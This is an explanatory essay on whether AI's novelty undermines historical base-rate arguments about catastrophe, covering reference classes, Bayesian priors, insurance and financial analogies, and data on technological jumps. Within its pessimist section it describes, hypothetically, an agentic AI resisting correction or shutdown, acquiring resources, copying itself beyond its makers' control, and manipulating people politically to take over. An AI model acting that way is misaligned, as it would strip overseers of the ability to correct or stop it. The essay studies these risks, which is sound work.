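# Does AI's novelty defeat arguments from historical base rates?

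## The argument from history and the reply that AI is new

To argue from historical base rates is to forecast an event from how often similar events have happened before. People argue this way against the warning that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could escape human control and wipe out humanity. They point out that earlier generations expected bomber aircraft, nuclear weapons or overpopulation to end civilization, and that civilization has survived. People who take the warning seriously usually reply that AI differs from every earlier technology, so the historical record has no bearing on it.

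The debate intensified in September 2026. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* traces that month's alarm to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the probability that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. On September 18, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) responded to that figure in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, writing that "such extravagant concerns are hardly new."

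Here, "optimist" means someone who thinks the historical record makes AI catastrophe unlikely, and "pessimist" means someone who thinks AI is too new for the record to support that conclusion. An optimist may still expect AI to do a good deal of harm, and a pessimist doesn't have to think catastrophe is likely.

### Base rate, reference class and catastrophe

A base rate is the frequency with which an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, and that set is called the reference class. Suppose a car insurer must price a policy for a 22-year-old who has never held one, and it has records of 10,000 one-year policies for drivers under 25, of whom 900 made a claim. If the insurer uses those policies as the reference class, the base rate is 9 percent. But the applicant also drives a small car and lives in a country town, and the claim rates for those groups may be 4 percent and 6 percent. The insurer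 therefore has to choose a reference class before it can calculate a base rate.

Anyone who argues from a base rate must also specify which outcome is being counted. Most of the 900 insurance claims will be for dents, so a 9 percent claim rate is no guide to the rate of fatal crashes. The outcome at issue with AI is catastrophe, which here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. A nuclear war that killed a hundred million people and left the rest to rebuild would not count, and neither would mass unemployment. Definitions in the literature vary. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the related term "existential risk" mainly for extinction, but notes that philosophers also apply it to a permanent collapse of civilization or an inescapable dystopia.

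Now suppose the applicant wants to insure a self-driving car. The insurer might charge the usual premium, or it might decide that the 9 percent figure does not apply because its files contain no vehicle of this kind. The second response relies on a novelty claim, which is the claim that a case differs so much from past cases that their base rate does not apply to it.

### The optimist argument

In premise form, the argument from history runs as follows.

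1. Many technologies aroused fears that they would prove ruinous.
2. Almost none of them ruined anyone on the feared scale.
3. AI is another such technology.
4. Therefore an AI catastrophe is improbable.

Defenders of the argument from history rarely set it out in steps. Swoboda and colleagues observe that critics of AI risk mostly write opinion pieces and give interviews, and they reconstruct three other popular arguments as premises and conclusions so that readers can test them. Doing the same for the argument from history is useful because different writers emphasize different premises.

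The investor Marc Andreessen gave a well-known version of the argument from history in 2023, writing on the site of the venture-capital firm a16z that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, "has sparked a moral panic." *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI as "the latest in a series of panics" and adds that all the earlier ones proved wrong. The subtitle of Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, presents history as "a helpful guide for what can often feel like unprecedented times." The word "feel" suggests a reply to the pessimist, which is that times can feel unprecedented without being so.

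These writers count different things. Andreessen counts technologies that people feared. Mueller counts alarms, mostly about war, such as the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 declaration that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war. The philosopher Carissa Véliz appeals to predictions in general, and in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026) she calls the human track record at forecasting disruptive technological events "abysmal." The choice of reference class affects the conclusion, because a clean record for feared technologies favours reassurance, whereas a poor record for predictions weakens confident reassurance as much as confident alarm.

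The "feared scale" in the second premise varies too. Dossier's newsletter article *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine panics, from writing to social media. It grants that AI could turn out differently, but calls the historical ledger "lopsided to the point of being nearly one-sided." Few of the nine fears involved extinction; Victorian critics of the bicycle, for example, worried about riders' faces. A count that includes the bicycle measures how often feared technologies did the particular harm people feared, which is different from how often they caused a catastrophe.

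The most direct defence of the third premise, that AI belongs with these technologies, is Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*. It likens AI to slowly evolving technologies such as telephony and vaccines, and contrasts it with nuclear weapons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a related view, that AI is a "normal technology."

A more careful version of the argument uses the record to explain why alarms are so common. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes a recurring sequence. Intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilization if taken to its extreme, and their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, on looser assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years the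 public loses interest. On this account, the unjustified step is moving from "possible in principle" to "happening soon." Because the audience for such stories is large, an alarm's popularity, even among respected experts, is weak evidence for it. But the essay grants that each prediction needs to be assessed on its technical merits, so it does not dismiss a prediction just because earlier ones failed.

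Optimists also differ on why the past cases ended well. Mueller partly credits human restraint. He notes that the Cold War rivals built thousands of nuclear weapons and then wound down their conflict almost without violence, and he quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial on society's ability to restrain a dangerous innovation. If he is right, the base rate is low partly because people took precautions, and a forecast for AI based on it assumes comparable precautions.

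### The pessimist reply

The pessimist can accept the first two premises and attack the third.

1. The base rate for past technologies applies to AI only if AI resembles them in the respects that decided how they turned out.
2. AI has, or could come to have, three features that no past technology had:
   - it can be an agent;
   - it can copy itself;
   - it can exceed human ability.
3. These features affect whether a technology leads to catastrophe.
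4. Therefore the base rate does not apply to AI, and the record gives no reason to think an AI catastrophe improbable.

The conclusion removes a reason for confidence but does not show how likely catastrophe is. To argue that catastrophe is likely, writers need further premises about what an AI with these features would do.

An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions to suit its circumstances, whereas a tool only carries out a user's operation. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the usual account of why this difference matters. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas discovered when his food turned to gold. Intermediate goals such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping its goals unchanged will help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that is. So if its makers notice a problem and try to correct the system or switch it off,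 it may resist, unlike a bomber, which can kill a great many people but does not resist being grounded.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) draws the same contrast in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He recalls a child who sees creatures in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he writes, the light reveals "true creatures." The clothes stand for earlier alarms that proved unfounded, and many people would like the alarm about AI to be unfounded too.

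Self-copying comes up less often. Sharma's (2026) newspaper column *No fear of the future* calls AI unlike any technology "that we have ever seen before" and lists "self-replicating AI" among its developers' worries. The 2026 Substack essay *On AI Doom* describes a milder form, in which a company deploys one model to learn in a million places at once. If only the company can make copies, it can also stop. If a system could copy itself onto machines outside its makers' control, they would lose that option, because switching off any one machine would leave the others running.

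The standard support for superhuman ability is an analogy with other species. Human cognitive abilities allowed people to outcompete other animals for resources and drove many of them extinct, and *Facing ai extinction* (2023) argues that AI could likewise deprive humans of what they need to survive. More concretely, it adds that AI could displace people economically and, through manipulation, politically. *On AI Doom* defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds the best human expert at every cognitive task, and judges that an AI with goals hostile to human interests would probably need to reach that level to take over.

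This third feature is partly a forecast, which is why the premise includes the words "could come to have." *On AI Doom* gives only a 40 percent chance that anyone will build, within ten years, an AI that matches an average professional at virtually all economically valuable cognitive work, and a superintelligence would be far more capable than that. An optimist can therefore accept that a superhuman agent would be unprecedented and still doubt that one will exist soon.

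A system can also have one of these features without the others. A chess program plays chess better than any human, but it does not copy itself or pursue goals beyond the game. The argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct relies on agency and superhuman ability, and none of its five steps involves copying. A precedent for one feature would not make the other two less novel, and the combination might be unprecedented even if each feature had appeared somewhere before.

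### The rejoinder that past alarms claimed to be exceptions too

Optimists can accept all of this and reply that people who raised earlier alarms also thought they faced something new, and had reasons to think so. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that European civilization would be "wiped out" in the next war. He was speaking about flight, a real change in the technology of war, as the longer passage in Palladium shows, although Mueller connects the remark to chemical weapons. In the same debate, Clement Attlee said he did not believe that any defence against air attack existed. Aircraft did burn cities in the Second World War, and by Palladium's estimate the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, but European civilization survived both wars.

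People made such claims about early computers too. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* describes 1940s newspapers that called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" and warned that it might end up in control. The newspapers didn't say when this would happen, so a pessimist may think their warning was early rather than wrong.

The rejoinder takes its base rate from past claims of novelty rather than from feared technologies, as the original argument does. If people have often claimed that a danger was unlike all earlier ones, and have nearly always been wrong, then the claim that AI is different deserves little weight. *On AI Doom* supports this principle with the historian Thomas Macaulay's remark that earlier prophets of decline spoke "with just as much apparent reason." It concedes that if every generation had a well-argued fear of Armageddon, it would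 be rational to discount the present one.

The essay then denies that history fits this pattern. It finds that, of the earlier technologies it considers, only nuclear weapons caused a prolonged fear of human extinction among both experts and the public, and it credits the good outcome so far to diplomacy and considerable luck. Mueller counts many failed alarms while *On AI Doom* counts a single comparable case, so much of the disagreement is about which alarms to include. A pessimist can also reply that AI's claim to novelty is better than all the earlier ones, to which optimists object that nothing could ever refute such a claim.

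### Three questions that the dispute runs together

The reply that AI is new raises three separate questions. The first is whether AI's properties differ from those of earlier technologies. The second is whether those differences would cause a different outcome. The third is how to estimate the probability of that outcome if they would, since past cases are then less informative. Someone can accept that AI is new and still deny that its newness affects the outcome.

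For the insurer, a car in a new shade of purple is new in a way that does not affect the risk of a crash, while a car that drives itself is new in a way that does. But the insurer cannot tell from the novelty alone whether claims will rise or fall. Its 9 percent figure has become a poor guide, and it has no better figure until it finds other evidence.

Many true statements about AI's novelty show only that AI is new. Sharma argues that AI, unlike steam or electricity, threatens moderately skilled white-collar workers more than factory workers. He also finds it unusual that the people who build and profit from AI are the most worried about it, and TechCentral.ie, on the optimists' side, agrees that this is new. In Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on technology policy at Oxford, argues that the speed and scale of AI make comparisons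 with the Industrial Revolution falsely reassuring. These may all be good reasons to expect disruption, but none yet explains how humanity would die out or lose control for good. There is a stronger case that agency, self-copying and superhuman ability matter, because each comes with a proposed route to such an outcome.

In describing a level of danger that no other human activity poses, Coxon compares risks directly and so assumes an answer to all three questions. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent addresses only probability. Mueller complains that such a number is safe for the person who gives it, because if humanity is still here in ten years, the alarmists can announce that they were "90 percent right." He is right that survival would not refute the forecast, but it would not refute a much lower one either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within the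 decade and another gives 0.1 percent. Their probabilities of survival are 0.9 and 0.999, so ten years of survival would favour the second forecaster by a ratio of about 1.11 to 1, which is weak evidence.

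## When past frequencies say something about a new case

### Why a single event has many base rates

The 22-year-old applicant for car insurance, whose claim rate could be 9, 4 or 6 percent depending on which group is used, is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, the outcome may have a different frequency in each, and we cannot tell from the frequencies alone which class to use.

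Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The insurer would look for policies held by drivers under 25 with small cars in country towns. If it finds 400 of them, with 20 claims, it can charge for a 5 percent risk. But if it finds only four, the rate among them is too unreliable to use. It then has to widen the class by ignoring the applicant's age, car or address, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify which.

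Adding detail makes the difficulty worse. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a life insurer that wants to know whether a client, Alice, will die within the year. If the insurer counts only past clients who were identical to Alice in every way, the reference class is empty. It has to include people who differ from her, and it can choose which differences to allow in many ways, each with its own death rate.

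This problem arises for people who equate probability with frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main accounts of probability face versions of it as well, except for those so permissive that they no longer explain why probabilities should guide decisions. He suggests treating every probability as conditional. The probability of a claim given that the driver is under 25 can then differ from its probability given that the car is small, without any conflict. But as Hájek concedes, this leaves the practical problem in place, because the insurer still needs one price. Calling the probability a degree of belief does not help either, because, as *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) points out, one must still work out which objective considerations ought to constrain that belief.

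Insurers can use claims to resolve disagreements between models, an option AI forecasters lack. Suppose two pricing models fit an insurer's records equally well but disagree about thousands of drivers. The insurer can pick out the drivers whom one model rates as much riskier than the other and count their claims. The result cannot match both predictions, so at least one model is wrong about that group, and the insurer can correct it. Roth and Tolbert show that repeating this procedure removes most of the disagreement between models, but stress that it does not determine the probability for any single person. An AI catastrophe, being permanent, can happen at most once, so nobody will ever have a long run of such forecasts to check.

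The reference class problem also shows why calling AI "unprecedented" settles little. Any event is the first of its kind if described in enough detail, and any event has precedents if described loosely enough. No insurer has ever covered this particular applicant in this car at this address, but insurers have covered many young drivers. Likewise, AI is the first technology to consist of large neural networks trained on much of the world's writing, but it is also one more invention that frightened people, as the bicycle did. Since it is always possible to find a description that makes AI unique or a class that contains it, pessimists and optimists need to argue about which differences affect the outcome.

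### Exchangeable cases and relevant differences

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti identified the judgement that allows past cases to inform a new one. A forecaster treats cases as exchangeable if she thinks the probability of a set of outcomes doesn't depend on which case had which outcome. For example, three drivers' insurance policies are exchangeable for her if she thinks a single claim is equally likely to come from any of them, and two claims are equally likely to come from any pair. *Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem* defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if, for every *n*, reordering the first *n* of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

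De Finetti proved that this judgement has a strong consequence. If an endless sequence of yes-or-no cases is exchangeable for a forecaster, her probabilities have the same form as if every case had the same unknown chance θ of a "yes," and she had spread her belief over the possible values of θ according to some distribution F. Her probability for a particular run of *n* cases with *k* "yes" outcomes is then

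∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dF(θ).

Her forecast depends on the count of the outcomes, whatever their order. Observing more cases changes her beliefs about θ, which in turn change her forecast for the next case, and this is how a base rate informs predictions about new events.

The data cannot establish whether a new case is exchangeable with past ones, though. An insurer with 10,000 car policies on file still has to decide whether a motorboat belongs with them. The optimist makes the same kind of judgement in the premise that AI is another such technology, which treats AI as exchangeable with earlier feared technologies with respect to catastrophe.

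The American philosopher Wesley Salmon worked out what it takes for a difference between cases to matter. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, built his account of explanation on statistical relevance instead of high probability, so that a factor can help to explain an outcome by changing its probability, even if the outcome remains unlikely. Salmon, in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, later defined the idea precisely. Let A be a reference class, B an outcome and C a property that some members of A have. Dividing A by C is relevant if the frequency of B in one of the resulting groups differs from its frequency in A as a whole, for instance if

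P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

A class is homogeneous for an outcome if no property divides it in a relevant way. Salmon meant this objectively, so a class that can be divided this way is not homogeneous, even if nobody has found the property that divides it.

On this view, the best class for a forecast is the broadest homogeneous one, whereas Reichenbach wanted the narrowest class with good statistics. If purple cars have the same claim rate as other cars, an insurer that classes them separately estimates their rate from less data and learns nothing from the separation.

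### A test for new features

Salmon's definition requires comparing two frequencies, and a new feature has no frequency yet. Suppose someone asks the insurer to cover a car without brakes. The insurer has never sold such a policy, so it cannot compare claim rates with and without brakes. It will still refuse, because it knows how crashes happen. A driver sees an obstacle, presses the brake pedal and either stops in time or does not, and removing the brakes changes that sequence.

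The same reasoning works in general. A base rate informs the forecast for a new case to the extent that the forecaster treats the new case as exchangeable with the old ones. A new feature gives her a reason to stop doing so only if it affects the probability of the outcome. While she has no observations of the feature, her grounds for thinking that it does must come from her knowledge of how the outcome arises. So **a new feature weakens a base rate only if it changes the process that produces the outcome.**

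A car in a new colour goes through the same sequence of obstacle, pedal and stop as any other car, so the 9 percent rate still applies. The rate would not carry over to a colour that other drivers cannot see at dusk, because drivers avoid crashes partly by seeing other cars. The process also includes the people involved. If fast drivers prefer red, red cars will have more claims even though the red paint doesn't cause the crashes, and an insurer would be right to treat the colour as evidence about the driver.

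Part of the record is still useful after the process changes. The files still show how often young drivers meet an obstacle that requires sudden braking, and the insurer could use that figure to estimate how long the brakeless car would last. It has to replace only the part of its estimate that depended on brakes. The process can also change over time in ways that affect every case, including old designs. Statisticians call this a structural break.

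Under this test, a pessimist about AI has to name the step on the way to catastrophe that agency, self-copying or superhuman ability would change. An optimist who wants to keep the base rate has to argue that the step would go much as it did before. Both have less direct evidence than the insurer, which knows about brakes from a great many crashes. No technology has wiped out humanity, so any account of how that would happen draws on theory and on smaller or only partly similar events.

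### No catastrophes in fifty cases

Suppose that AI passes the test, meaning that none of its new features matters, and that an optimist has listed 50 feared technologies, none of which caused a catastrophe. Treating the observed frequency of 0 out of 50 as a probability would imply that the next technology cannot cause a catastrophe, but 50 cases are far too few to establish that. Statisticians have several ways to estimate a more sensible probability from a record with no catastrophes.

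The oldest is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which *Probability and Induction* (Psillos and Stergiou, 2024) proves. After *k* occurrences in *n* cases, the rule gives the next case a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no occurrences in 50 cases, that is 1/52, or about 1.9 percent. Laplace's starting assumption, or prior, is that every value of the unknown chance θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the chance is θ, the probability of no occurrences in 50 cases is (1 − θ)^50, so seeing none makes large values of θ much less likely. Weighting each value of θ by that probability and taking the average gives 1/52.

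Many statisticians prefer the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior instead, which puts more weight on values of θ close to 0 or 1. It suits someone who suspects that technologies of a given kind either almost never or almost always end in catastrophe. The formula becomes (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), and the estimate falls to 0.5/51, or about 1 percent.

One can also set an upper bound on θ without a prior, by finding the rate above which a clean run of 50 cases would occur less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − θ)^50 equal to 0.05 gives θ = 5.8 percent. The rule of three approximates this 95 percent upper bound as 3/*n* after *n* clean cases, which gives 6 percent here. The bound is not an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, since the record is also compatible with a rate of zero.

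These calculations assume that the next case has the same chance of catastrophe as each of the 50, and the upper bound also requires the cases to be independent. Even if these assumptions hold, the forecast depends largely on the prior. The table shows the forecast for the next case under four priors, before any cases and after 50 or 500 without a catastrophe.

| Prior | No cases yet | 50 clean cases | 500 clean cases |
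|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.67% | 0.17% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.02% | 0.002% |

Both standard priors give the first technology an even chance of ending humanity, which hardly anyone believes. The last two rows describe forecasters who start at a more plausible 1 percent. After the same 50 clean cases, their forecasts differ by a factor of 34, because the forecaster with the Beta(1, 99) prior was fairly sure the rate was around 1 percent, while the other thought it was probably close to zero, with a small chance of being very high.

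The record of 50 clean cases cannot settle their disagreement. It does rule out true rates around 20 percent, at which the chance of such a record would be about 1 in 70,000. But that chance would be 61 percent at a true rate of 1 percent and 99.5 percent at a true rate of 1 in 10,000. The record therefore favours the lower of these two rates by only 1.6 to 1, although they would justify very different precautions. A clean record is even weaker evidence about harms with a fat tail, where rare extremes cause most of the damage.

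### Freitas-Groff's estimates for AI

The most thorough attempt to apply this kind of calculation to AI is the economist Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). Freitas-Groff looked for classes that would at least loosely include superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in all areas. He found five that yield a probability of human extinction. These are his figures for a fifty-year period.

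| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Extinctions per invention (none so far), with a prior | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious or fatal defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
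| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics | Published estimates of extinction risk | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

Optimists usually have the class of past inventions in mind. Freitas-Groff used the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, and since no invention has caused human extinction, his estimate is 1/(2 + 2n), where *n* is the number of threatening inventions. His estimates range from 0.6 to 6.3 percent only because he counted those inventions in different ways. He got the lowest estimate by counting individual inventions for which he could imagine a story ending in something like extinction, which corresponds to an *n* of about 81. Grouping those inventions into distinct categories reduced *n* to about 9 and raised the estimate to 5 percent. For the highest estimate, he took the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly describe as extinction risks and applied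 it to the past, which implies only about 7 threatening inventions. He also calculated how high the rate could be before the chance of seeing no extinctions fell below 1 percent, and got between 5.5 and 49 percent.

His species figures depend just as much on a choice of class. About half of all species of megafauna (the largest land animals) died out after humans reached them, as did 67 percent of megafauna genera. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Using great apes as the class lowers the 50 percent to about 6 percent, and using primates, of which there are some 450 species, lowers it to 0.1 percent. He also had to decide how quickly AGI would act. He gave half the weight to the pace of a biological species, at which almost nothing would happen within fifty years, and half to a much faster pace derived from the amount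 of computation AGI would perform.

Freitas-Groff estimates the probability of AGI-caused extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combines and interprets the classes. His lowest average, about 0.03 percent, is a geometric mean, which classes with tiny rates pull down sharply. His highest, about 4 percent, is an ordinary weighted average. He gives the most weight to the species class and the next most to known extinction threats.

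Freitas-Groff indirectly measures the risk of the other kind of catastrophe, permanent loss of human control, by estimating the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control. He bases this on the land that humans have taken over from other species, the assets of governments and companies, the spread of automation and how often major inventions have transformed society. His estimates range from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of 16 to 26 percent. AGI's control of resources need not be harmful, since people might still decide what AI does with them. He expects the total existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, to lie between his figures for extinction and for control.

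He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, admits to playing "a bit fast and loose" with the model, and urges readers to adjust his figures using their own judgement. None of the distributions he fitted to AI incidents passed a test of fit. He thinks the estimates from past inventions are too high, because the prior starts at 50 percent and leaves out humanity's survival over hundreds of thousands of years. He suspects the estimates from known threats are too low, because an agent that pursues a goal could kill everyone more easily than an accident could. People can also only observe a history in which humanity has survived, and this selection effect may make long-standing natural risks look rarer than they are compared with recent man-made ones.

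Critics of such exercises complain of "reference class tennis," in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff concedes that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large," but thinks it useful to see which classes a given forecast requires. An extinction probability well into double digits requires relying on the megafauna. Past inventions give little support for a figure far below 1 percent, at least with Freitas-Groff's prior, so an optimist who wants one has to turn to a class such as asteroids.

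The test from the brakeless car helps to judge those choices. Asteroid impacts and AGI would arise in almost entirely different ways, so the rarity of large impacts is no evidence about how often AI would go wrong. They do share the final step, killing people in every part of the world, and the estimates for known threats show how difficult that is by accident. The megafauna class contains a relevant difference in Salmon's sense. By Freitas-Groff's figures, humans wiped out 62 to 80 percent of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia. Anyone who forecasts from the megafauna therefore has to say which of these cases AGI would resemble, rather than use the average for all continents.

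## How often claims that this time is different were right

Optimists say that people who raised past alarms also claimed their case was an exception, implying that such claims have a poor record. Nobody has measured that record across all subjects. The closest evidence comes from finance, where "this time is different" is a well-known mistake, and from the history of technology, where researchers have measured how often progress departed from its past trend.

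### Financial crises

In *This Time is Different*, the economists Reinhart and Rogoff (2008) studied government defaults and the banking crises, exchange-rate crashes, inflation and currency debasement that often accompany them. Their history runs from England's fourteenth-century default to the American subprime mortgage crisis. In a book with the same main title, Rogoff and Reinhart (2009) cover sixty-six countries on five continents.

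Reinhart and Rogoff find that almost every country defaults repeatedly on its way from emerging market to advanced economy. They think the years or decades that usually separate major defaults create the illusion that the danger has passed. They also show that some supposed novelties are old, such as domestic debt, which a government issues at home and which many people believed was peculiar to modern finance.

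We can't use this work to estimate how often claims of novelty are right, because it covers only periods that ended in crisis. Suppose investors said "this time is different" before 20 crashes and also during 60 booms that ended without a crash. A historian who studied only the crashes would find that the claim was wrong all 20 times, although it was right in 60 of the 80 cases.

Before the stock market crash of October 1987, share prices had more than tripled in five years, and some people argued that this time they would not fall. *Will It Be Different This Time?*, a 1996 memo by the investor Howard Marks, lists their reasons: the economy could now correct itself painlessly, foreigners had plenty of dollars and nowhere better to invest them, shares were no more expensive than other assets, and there were hopes for world peace and a return to the gold standard. On October 11, Anise Wallace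 argued in the *New York Times* that this market cycle was no different from earlier ones, while acknowledging that some of the reasons contained some truth. Eight days later, the market fell by 22 percent in a day. Foreigners really had been buying American shares, but that did not prevent the crash.

Similar claims returned in the 1990s, when many people believed that a "new economy" had replaced the old one. Marks wrote his memo after a 1996 *Wall Street Journal* article reported a consensus that the business cycle had been "tamed." People who held this view argued that services had largely replaced more volatile manufacturing, that global trade spread the risk, and that a recovery without a boom need not end in a bust. The economist John Kay recalls the internet analyst Mary Meeker announcing "a brave new world for valuation methodologies." According to *This Time It's Different* (Marks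 2019), shares in the S&P 500 index cost 32 times their companies' annual earnings by the start of 2000, about twice the post-war average, and then lost almost half their value.

Yet some of the optimists of 1996 were right. The chairman of the oil company Amoco saw no reason why the expansion could not last until the turn of the century, and it lasted until March 2001. The Dow Jones index stood at 6,547 on the day of Marks's memo and passed 11,700 in January 2000. The expansion was unusually long, as some had claimed it would be, although the claim that recessions were over was false. How often novelty claims succeed therefore depends on which claims are counted and how long one waits before judging them.

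### Dismissing danger and announcing it

An investor who says that this time is different usually means that an old danger no longer applies, while a pessimist about AI means that an old reassurance no longer does. The historical records also differ, since financial history is full of crashes but no technology has yet caused a catastrophe.

The analogy with finance counts against the pessimist if its lesson is that people exaggerate how new their situation is, but against the optimist if its lesson is that people who have had a long quiet spell find reasons to expect it to continue. Reinhart and Rogoff attribute the illusion to the long gaps between defaults, which fits the second lesson better. An optimist can answer that the bankers were ignoring earlier crashes, while there is no earlier technological catastrophe to ignore.

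Investors sometimes say "this time is different" to warn of danger. Wallace noted that they say it at market bottoms as well as tops, and Popik writes in *The four most expensive words in the English language* that the fund manager John Templeton wanted to avoid panic selling as well as frenzied buying. A panicking investor who believes that prices will never recover is making the same kind of claim as the pessimist about AI. Such investors have usually been wrong, but those who sold their Russian shares early in 1917 were right, because the Bolsheviks soon abolished private ownership of the companies.

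Alarms about population resemble the AI dispute even more closely. When the world's population reached seven billion in 2011, the economist Marc Bellemare complained that many commentators were declaring the old rules obsolete and predicting an era of famine. He replied that people had always developed the technology to feed themselves. The population has since passed eight billion without a general famine. This is a clear failure of a prediction that new conditions would bring danger, though it is only one case.

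### Templeton's one in five

Investors often repeat Templeton's supposed remark that people who say things are different this time are right 20 percent of the time. The earliest source seems to be Wallace's article, which Marks quotes at length. Wallace wrote that Templeton "concedes" the 20 percent, but she didn't quote his words or mention any data.

No text by Templeton appears to contain the 20 percent figure. Firstlinks' *Are these the four most-costly words in investing?* reproduces his own version of the warning, which is about an investor who says that this time is different "when in fact it's virtually a repeat of an earlier situation." This covers only the cases in which the investor is wrong, so it doesn't indicate how common they are. In a later memo, quoted in The Irrelevant Investor's *Broad observations about historic calculations are not a sufficient foundation*, Marks repeats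 the figure and bets that the true share is now "a lot higher" because of technology. He gives no data either, so the figure is best treated as an experienced investor's guess.

Even an accurate figure for how often claims that this time is different were right would do little to support optimism about AI. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent if AI resembles past technologies and 10 percent if its novelty is real. If there is a one in five chance that the novelty is real, the overall risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 percent, nearly three times the estimate that ignores novelty.

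### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has looked for past technologies that broke sharply with earlier trends. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching online for graphs with abrupt changes. They then looked for measures with usable historical data, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. They warn that their sample is "heavily skewed" towards jumps because they were looking for them.

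The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and has now reached 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump of at least 100 years large, and called it robust if they judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

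AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends, of which 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more and 15 had a large one. But many of those trends were too irregular for a jump to be surprising, and only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. The table describes these events, with the two telegraph cables in one row. Its figures come mostly from Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*.

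| Event | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 metres | 62.5 metres |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Weight of largest ship | – | About 5 times as heavy |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Highest altitude reached by a man-made object | About 1 mile | 25 miles |
| Transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | Time to send a short message across the Atlantic | Over a week | A few hours in 1858 |
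| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Fastest liner | About 4 times as fast |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | About 560 metres | About 1,070 metres |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power relative to the same weight of TNT | About 2 | About 4,500 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time for a weapon to travel from Moscow to New York | About 14 hours | About 24 minutes |
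| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconduction | Roughly 30 to 40 kelvin | Over 90 kelvin |

The 1858 cable was the more extreme of the two. *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress* puts it 2,085 years ahead of the trend that ships had set.

Grace reports that 32 percent of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point. She treats this as an upper limit on the share for technological trends in general because of how the researchers chose the trends. The figure also counts jumps in particular measures, most of which had nothing to do with danger. The ship *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure, and nobody built anything taller than the pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

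Whether a jump was surprising could depend on which reference class an observer used. The missile of 1957 broke the trend in how fast weapons crossed the Atlantic, which until then had gone by ship or plane. But a rocket must travel extremely fast to coast that far. Grace points out that someone who followed the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted that the speed record would jump as soon as one had the range.

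### Two real breaks and two exaggerated ones

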